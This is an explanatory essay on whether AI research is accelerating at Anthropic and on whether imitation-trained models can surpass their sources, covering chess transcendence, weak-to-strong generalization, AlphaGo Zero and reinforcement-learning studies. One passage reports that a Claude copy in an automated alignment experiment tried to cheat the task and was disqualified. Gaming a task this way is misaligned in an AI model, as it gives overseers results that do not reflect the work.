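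METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

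| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* |
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Infobae |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
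| Analysis that adds other companies' models | 1.4 | Lorica |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes roughly 80% of today's speed-up to AI assistance, though it is far from sure of the number and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders must largely trust this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

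The index has weaknesses unrelated to redaction. It covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also warned that the earlier rate of progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better than it is. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

Still, this is better evidence than the coding figures, because it measures the results of the research rather than the researchers' activity. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since moved closer to that position. Cotra notes that Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing says the company "may imminently meet" the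 threshold of dramatic acceleration, and she thinks it already has.

### From twice the progress to ten times the thinking

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, all of the acceleration has to come from better methods. In that case, Cotra estimates that researchers would need to improve their methods 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

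Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With the same experimental resources, doubling that rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then accounts for the easy discoveries having already been made, which raises the present figure to perhaps ten.

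She suggests imagining each researcher inside a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. This is a modest version of Vinge's weak superhumanity, and even at this speed most of the gain from faster thinking is lost in the rest of the process.

Cotra calls the figure very uncertain. It agrees with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put the benefit of the latest model as high as twelvefold, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Infobae reports that METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

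In both Cotra's model and Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up of researchers can double overall progress, but the two differ sharply on what further speed-ups would achieve. Under Amdahl's law, the doubling implies that the work AI speeds up makes up about 56% of the total, so even infinitely fast researchers would raise the overall gain only from 2 times to 2.25 times. Cotra's model has no such limit. Another tenfold increase in labour would make researchers find new methods about three times as fast again, even without more computing for experiments.

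The models differ because Amdahl's law treats experiments as a fixed delay, whereas in Cotra's model better ideas can partly make up for fewer experiments. The available evidence somewhat favours Cotra's model. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its conclusion.

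### Whether the loop has closed

Much of the argument about the singularity depends on these measurements. Van Rooyen found two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman, divided over whether the singularity has begun, though both use recursive self-improvement as the test.

On a loose reading, Anthropic has probably passed the test, since Claude helps build models that are then better at helping. A stricter reading would require AI to do this without people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research is advancing mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, although METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. McCandlish also reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026) notes that there is no evidence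 yet of a self-sustaining cycle. It lists research judgement among the things that could slow such a cycle, along with computing resources and the difficulty of turning good benchmark scores into useful systems.

Progress towards the stricter version has still been quick. In October 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the field had reached only "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* A year later he told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. Daily Maverick reports that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, now expects AI to outperform the leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, though it adds that the group's models may well be wrong.

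Forecasts like this one depend on progress continuing to accelerate. METR found that progress became about twice as fast around October 2025, but we can't tell from one speedup whether there will be another. If the pace stays at double the old rate, Anthropic will do ten years' research in five, which would be impressive but far short of a speed explosion. If Cotra is right that discoveries keep getting harder, even holding the new pace will require more help from AI every month. Progress could then look steady from outside while people did less and less of the work.

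## Whether imitation is capped by what it imitates

The claim that imitation has a ceiling compares machines with people who have done the same amount of thinking, so running a mind faster doesn't affect it. Those who believe in a ceiling usually argue that language models learn by copying people, and a copy seems unlikely to be better than the original. This worry is older than electronic computers.

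### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing gave several replies in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the machines she knew, and that her remark did not rule out a machine that could learn. He answered the objection that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. If building on other people's ideas rules out originality, then people aren't original either.

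Turing also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. This is weak evidence, since a coin toss can surprise people too. But Turing thought that people who deny machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would achieve nothing. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. It did only what he had ordered, but he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from the replies they had already seen.

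Nobody writes the rules that a language model follows, so the modern objection is about the training text instead. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, gave this objection its best-known name. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to their meaning. Even if this describes language models fairly, it doesn't limit how well they can perform, since a chess program can beat the world champion without understanding what a king is.

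Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, describe AI models as "efficient imitation engines" and as "cultural technologies" that, like libraries, help people pass on what they know. They tested whether the models of the time could design new tools and discover what causes what, and compared the answers with children's. They concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to do what a child can. AI has since become much better at working out the rules of unfamiliar games. But today's systems are also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success does not show that text and images would have been enough.

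### The formal case for a ceiling

The argument for a ceiling is that pretraining penalises a model for being right more often than the people it learns from. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question say A, which is correct, and 40% say B. If a model gives A a probability of *q*, its average penalty during pretraining is −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*). This penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *q* is exactly 0.6. If the model gave A a probability of 0.9, the penalty would be about 0.98.

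Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a proof. They imagined *k* experts who all answer the same kinds of question, and a model with unlimited data that can learn any pattern. The model that minimises the penalty reproduces the experts' average exactly:

f(y | x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

Here f₁(y | x) is the probability that expert 1 gives answer *y* to question *x*, and f(y | x) is the same probability for the model. If the model chooses its answers with these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. Experts who score 50, 60 and 70 produce a model that scores 60 on average. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the model's expected score can't exceed the best expert's.

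Long tasks may be even harder for an imitator, because its errors can compound. A model that has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and recovers immediately will get an average of 0.1 steps wrong in a 100-step task. But an imitator may have few examples of how to recover, because the skilled people it copies rarely get into the situations its mistakes lead to. If one mistake ruins every later step, the average rises to about 5 wrong steps in 100 and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. This argument is weaker for models that learn from human text, which contains many examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes.

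### Taking the majority's answer

The proof applies only to a model that chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities, and developers can change this by adjusting a setting called the temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model in the example above gives the correct answer 60% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at 0.1 about 98% of the time. Near zero it almost always gives the answer with the highest probability.

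Lowering a model's temperature amounts to taking a vote among the people it learned from. Suppose 101 people each get 60% of yes-or-no questions right and make mistakes independently of one another. A model that has learned exactly how they answer scores 60% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it gives the majority's answer, which is right on about 98% of questions. With three such people instead of 101, the majority would be right only about 65% of the time.

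The people don't have to be right most of the time, as long as their mistakes are scattered. If 20% of them give the correct answer and the other 80% are spread evenly over twenty wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 4% of the votes.

Voting cannot remove a mistake that most people share. If 60% of the sources contain the same myth, a model at a temperature of 1 repeats it 60% of the time, while a model at a temperature near zero repeats it every time. Voting among copies of a single AI model has the same problem, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

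### Chess programs that beat their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in chess. They trained small language models on text records of online games between people. The models saw only the moves and the result, not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at various strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

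At a temperature of 0.001, the model that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1,300 both reached around 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage can expect to score about 95%. So the first model was far better than anyone it learned from, and its errors evidently didn't compound enough over a game to cancel the gain.

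Most of the improvement came from a few important positions. For the 1,000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. Several language models also answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures, so the effect is not limited to chess.

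The 1,500 model did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players choose more similar moves, and they found less variety in that model's training games. They write that a 1,000-rated player may resemble a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500-rated player does not resemble a 2,000-rated one in the same way. Even if a vote reveals what a group mostly knows, it cannot supply an idea that nobody in the group has had.

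These results show that a copy can be better than the original, which refutes the simplest argument for a ceiling. They leave open whether imitation can surpass the best people, because a rating of 1,500 is far below a grandmaster's. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Combining what different people know

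*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform every source it imitates. The first is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. The second is skill selection, in which the model relies on different people for different subjects. The third is skill generalisation, in which it combines their knowledge to answer questions that none of them could answer.

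To test all three, they invented several thousand groups of linked facts about fictional people and places. They created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them elsewhere.

In the denoising test, each expert was right about 20% of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it was about as accurate as a single expert.

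Selection can work even when most people share a mistake, as long as those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose most of the public believes a myth about contract law, but lawyers write 70% of the text on contracts. The right answer is then the most common one in the text. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those. With enough experts, the models came close to perfect accuracy.

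A model that could do this in every field would match the best source in each. It would surpass every individual person under the Pareto dominance test, because nobody is best at everything. But it would not beat the best person in any field, so the ceiling claim would still be true.

Generalisation goes further and proved much harder. One expert might know who a person's spouse is, and another where that spouse was born. The model has to say where the person's spouse was born, although nobody has put the two facts together. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which answers were common. More varied wording in the training text raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because it could then look up one fact at a time.

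People combine facts this way all the time, so even a perfect score would not have been superhuman. But no person has read more than a tiny fraction of the scientific literature, and a model that was good at combining facts could connect findings from fields whose experts never talk to each other. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

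### Students that outperform their teachers

A model can also surpass the source it learned from most recently. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied how people might supervise machines more capable than themselves, with a small language model standing in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it answer new questions. They then trained a much larger model on those answers alone, mistakes included, and another copy of the larger model on the correct answers for comparison.

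Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (copy with correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy with correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only imitated its teacher would recover none of it. In the experiments, students nearly always did better than their teachers, but how much better depended heavily on the task:

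| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10% |

Burns and colleagues then also rewarded the student during training for keeping its own answer when it disagreed with the teacher. On the language benchmarks, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the weakest teacher.

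The students could do this because they had already learned a great deal from pretraining, and the teacher's answers mostly showed them which task to do. Burns and colleagues note that the pretraining text contained human-level work on similar tasks, which may have made the results better than they would be for abilities no human has. Their experiments show that a student can surpass its last teacher, but not that it can surpass all its sources, including the people who wrote the pretraining text.

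Later work supports this explanation but shows it is incomplete. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. It points to complementary knowledge, meaning that each gets some questions right that the other gets wrong. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved something similar for a simple model, in which the student learns the easy parts of a task from its teacher and relies on its own broader pretraining for the hard parts.

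But in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) found that a student can beat its teacher without any such advantage. In their basic mathematical model, teacher and student are equally capable and learn by the same method, and the student sees only the teacher's answers. The student still does better if the number of answers is in the right range. It needs enough to learn the pattern, but not so many that it also copies the teacher's mistakes. Within that range, it has too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly, and the part it fails to reproduce can be mostly error.

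The upper limit appears in real language models too. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that students outperform their teachers only when the amount of teacher-written text is limited. With enough of it, a student gets worse again until it only matches its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training the student for too long, and adds that the teacher must already be fairly good. So the formal argument is right about what perfect imitation would produce, but students can beat their teachers because they imitate them imperfectly in a way that helps.

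AI has recently become good at finding such ways. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days and recovered 97%. Their best method also worked well on mathematics but only moderately on coding, and it made no statistically significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. One copy tried to cheat on the mathematics by ignoring the teacher and having the student give the most common answer, which was usually correct, and Anthropic disqualified the entry.

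### When predicting is harder than writing

The proof of a ceiling compares the model with experts who see a question and then answer it, but much of what people write isn't produced that way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a general argument. To predict the murderer's name when the detective is about to announce it, a model has to work out from the clues who did it. The author may never have had to solve the mystery, because she could choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards.

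Arithmetic gives a clearer case. Someone writing "8,633 = 89 × 97" can pick the two primes and multiply them, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" must find the factors, which is harder. If the primes had 300 digits each, a computer could still multiply them instantly, but no known method would let today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A model that predicted such text perfectly would therefore be far better at factorising than the people who wrote it. Scientific papers are often similar. Researchers learn the results by running the experiment, whereas a model that predicts them from the description of the method has to work them out.

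Finzi and colleagues tested this with sequences of eight symbols. A program generated the sequences from a table of the probabilities that each symbol would follow each of the others. The models saw the sequences but only part of the table. They learned to fill in the missing part from the patterns in each sequence, which the program had never needed to do.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on records of chess games. Some models saw the moves followed by the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The models with the harder task were later better at judging who was winning, but no better at chess puzzles. This is some evidence that harder prediction can teach skills useful elsewhere.

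But a model may never acquire an ability that its task requires. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on a cellular automaton, a row of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They hid some of the starting cells and had the models predict the row four steps later. The computing needed to learn this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. A model is similarly unlikely to learn to factorise 600-digit numbers from reading examples.

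A model that can find the right answer may still give the popular one, because pretraining rewards it for matching what people wrote. Developers would then need another kind of training, such as reinforcement learning, to get the model to give the right answer.

### Whether training can create information

A more general argument holds that no amount of clever training can get more out of human text than people put into it. Its mathematical basis is a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

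I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

- W is whatever we want to know about the world.
- X is the data we have collected.
- Y is anything that a person or machine computes from X without collecting more data.
- I(X; W) is the mutual information between X and W, which measures how much X reveals about W on average.

For example, if a photograph is so blurred that it contains no trace of a digit on a number plate, no software can recover that digit from the photograph. It can only guess, perhaps using what it has learned from other photographs.

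The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for how hard a calculation is. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so by the theorem's measure, factorising it adds no information. The argument for a ceiling therefore relies on the mistaken assumption Turing described, that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, shows how misleading traditional measures of information can be. It learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any person. The rules and the learning method can both be described briefly, yet the finished network contains megabytes of learned weights. Finzi and colleagues point out that, by the traditional measures, AlphaZero had learned almost nothing.

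They propose a different measure, epiplexity, which depends on how much computing power the learner has. It starts from the shortest description of the data that the learner can use within its computing budget. One part of that description is a model of the patterns in the data, and the size of that model is the epiplexity. The rest specifies whatever the model fails to predict, and counts as randomness. A simple repeating pattern has little of either, while random noise has a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity.

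On this account, calculation can create information. Finzi and colleagues ran three cellular automata for 48 steps from random starting rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final rows. Each automaton follows one of 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify it. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern that the models learned quickly. Rule 30 produced what looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept learning more of their structure as they trained. A learner with unlimited computing could have applied the 8-bit rule each time, but the models had to learn shortcuts that took far more than 8 bits to describe.

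Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether the structure is useful. A model could learn a great deal about rule 54 and be no better at anything else. Their result removes an argument that imitation is capped by what it imitates, but it doesn't show that any model has exceeded what it imitates.

The inequality still sets a limit in sciences that depend on observation, as in Kelly's example of ageing cells. But in mathematics, the axioms already determine everything anyone can prove from them, so what a model can find depends on how well it searches rather than on how much its sources proved.

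## Learning from results instead of from people

Unlike imitation, which needs examples to copy, reinforcement learning needs only a score. If a verifier provides the score, nobody has to know the answer in advance. A proof checker, for example, will accept a correct proof of a theorem that no person has managed to prove.

The formal ceiling on imitation doesn't apply to learning from results, because it depends on training that rewards a model for matching its sources. But that doesn't show how far learning from results can go. It has produced board game programs that play much better than the best people, but researchers still disagree about whether it gives language models new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

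### How AlphaGo Zero learned

DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned from the moves of human experts and then improved by playing. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games.

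AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Its weights start out random, so its first games are nonsense. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 simulated lines of play. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability and moves that have led to good positions so far.
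2. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual results.
4. The new network takes over the next round of games if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the old one.

Apart from a small term that discourages large weights, the penalty for each position is

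penalty = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a), summed over every move a

- z is 1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.
- v is the network's estimate of z.
- π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a.
- p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a.

The second half is almost the same as the penalty in pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of from a person. In a sense, AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator, but it imitates its own play after a search, which is usually much stronger than the network's first choice. As the network catches up, the search gets stronger again because it uses the improved network.

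After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

### The same network with two kinds of training

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that match doesn't show that self-play was the reason it won. So Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on records of human games. In positions from professional games, the human-trained network's top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network.

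But the self-play program was the better player, and it overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. Both had 0.4 seconds to think about each move, so the difference came from what they had learned. Although the self-play network was worse at predicting professionals' moves, it was better at predicting who would win their games, with an average squared error of 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network.

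DeepMind later trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against earlier programs. On this rating scale, a player 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of games.

| Program | What it learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
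| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 rating points. If the rating formula holds over such a large gap, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Still, by playing the move it rated highest, the network alone played nearly as well as AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. The network had evidently learned much of what once required search.

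AlphaGo Zero examines more positions than people do, which is a form of thinking for longer, but this doesn't seem to be the only reason it beats them. If it were, the program trained on human games should have played as well as the self-play program when given the same time to think. Someone who believes in the ceiling could still object that the ratings alone don't rule out this explanation, since the network without search was not clearly better than the best professionals.

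AlphaGo Zero also learned things that people had not taught it or, in some cases, had not known. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer new variations on them. It was slow to understand ladders, a type of capture that beginners learn early, so it wasn't simply retracing the path that people take. (Chess grandmasters have since learned new concepts from its successor, AlphaZero.)

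People still supplied the rules, the scoring and a network design that suited a square board. Go is also very convenient for this kind of learning because a computer can simulate it perfectly and always determine who has won.

### Rewarding a language model's own attempts

Language models can learn from results in a similar way, usually without a separate search. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the most common method, each attempt at a problem scores 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then calculates how much to strengthen or weaken it:

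advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced much more strongly. But if all the attempts fail, however many there are, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

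Self-play mostly avoids this difficulty. AlphaGo Zero's opponent was always as good as it was, so every game had a winner to learn from, even when both sides played badly. A language model attempting a very hard problem has no evenly matched opponent, so it may fail every time and have no success to learn from.

This is why researchers ask whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

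pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 50% makes the model far more useful but does not give it a new ability, because it could already solve the problem occasionally.

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over all of them, and training can push the two ends of the scale in opposite directions. Here is an invented example with two problems:

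| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times better on a single attempt, but there is now a problem that it can't solve at all.

### The evidence that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures.

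In one experiment, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 mathematics problems. These are its scores on the training problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On a set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 with repeated attempts, including all 19 that a trained version solved.

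A model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly. Guessing therefore explains little of the result, at least on that set.

Language seems much harder to explore than Go. A Go player has at most 362 options per move, including passing, whereas a language model chooses from a large vocabulary thousands of times in one answer. Random attempts would almost never produce a correct proof. The model therefore has to start from what it learned in pretraining, and its attempts rarely stray far from that.

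Even if they are right, the base model's limit is not the human limit. Suppose a base model could prove a theorem that no mathematician had managed to prove, but only once in 10,000 attempts. Training that made it succeed half the time would add no ability by this test, yet the model would reliably do something no person had done. Someone who holds the imitation view could attribute some of that gain to speed, since the trained model saves thousands of attempts, but would still have to explain how the base model ever got the proof right.

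### Getting past the base model

One reply, associated with a 2025 project called ProRL, is that the training runs behind such results were too short. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists longer, carefully controlled training among the methods that can extend what a model can solve. The careful control must matter as well as the length, because in the experiment above the model's pass@256 kept falling as training went on.

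Cai and colleagues used a different method. It gives a model 256 attempts at each problem to find out which problems it can barely solve and which it can't. A teacher model then writes worked solutions to just twenty problems near that boundary, and the first model trains on these before going back to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

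This shows that a little help can get training past a problem on which every attempt fails. But the help came from another model's solutions, so it is weaker evidence that a model can learn new methods from results alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that copying a stronger model's reasoning extends what a model can solve, even though imitation is supposedly what limits it.

However, a newer result shows that coverage can rise without a teacher. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with a billion weights through 13 stages of training on school mathematics. Its accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that training only sharpened what the model knew, because it could already solve nearly all the problems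 beforehand and its internal activity distinguished correct reasoning from mistakes about equally well throughout.

By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but were clearly connected with it by the end. The paper interprets these as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch, but they could also be patterns that the model already had and began to use for reasoning.

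### Whether better steps add up to new abilities

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that sharpening can itself create abilities, because hard problems have many steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, that rises to about 17% (0.7⁵). Making each step a little over twice as reliable therefore makes the model about 70 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

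Researchers tested models on four systems of algebra, invented so that the models could not have seen the problems before. In one, each letter from A to Z stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters, letter by letter, starting again at A after Z. For example, ACZ plus BBC is BDB. The models trained only on single operations and then had to carry out two to five in a row. A base model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it could solve 22.6% of them, and it succeeded on those about 60% of the time on average.

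That is a large improvement, but failing 128 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. By the pass@k formula, a model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and over 90% in 1,000. Before training, the model may therefore have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, though very rarely. In practice, the difference between very rare success and none matters less as problems get longer. With ten steps, the same improvement would raise the success rate from about one in 170,000 to one in 35, which is frequent enough for the model to start learning from its successes on those problems too. Training could then move on to even longer ones.

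This would let a language model improve round after round, somewhat as AlphaGo Zero did. But getting better at single steps doesn't always make a model better at combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences of operations. Training on sequences also helped with single operations, but training on single operations gave little or no help with sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

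The gap was widest on tasks where the models had to work out several branches and then combine them. The models were already nearly perfect at the individual steps, but they lacked the ability to keep track of earlier results and combine them, and they had to practise whole tasks to learn it. Even then, their accuracy fell sharply as the tasks grew longer.

The same study directly compares imitation with learning from results. He and colleagues gave one model worked solutions to copy and had another learn from whether its own answers were correct. Both trained on small problems. The imitator did well on problems of the same size but much worse on larger ones, where the model that learned from results did better. This resembles the Go experiment, though the scale was far smaller and the models performed far below the best human level.

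Arithmetic puzzles give a similar result. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (5 + 7) × 2 = 24. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, but remained unreliable on certain lopsided structures.

So reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills in ways they hadn't practised. Whether it can teach a skill with no basis in pretraining is still unclear, as *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) acknowledges. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that the leading companies train.

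### Learning from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predict that AI systems will learn mainly by acting and seeing what happens, and that human data will become much less important. Silver had already given some of the reasons in DeepMind's 2017 announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, where he and Demis Hassabis wrote that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

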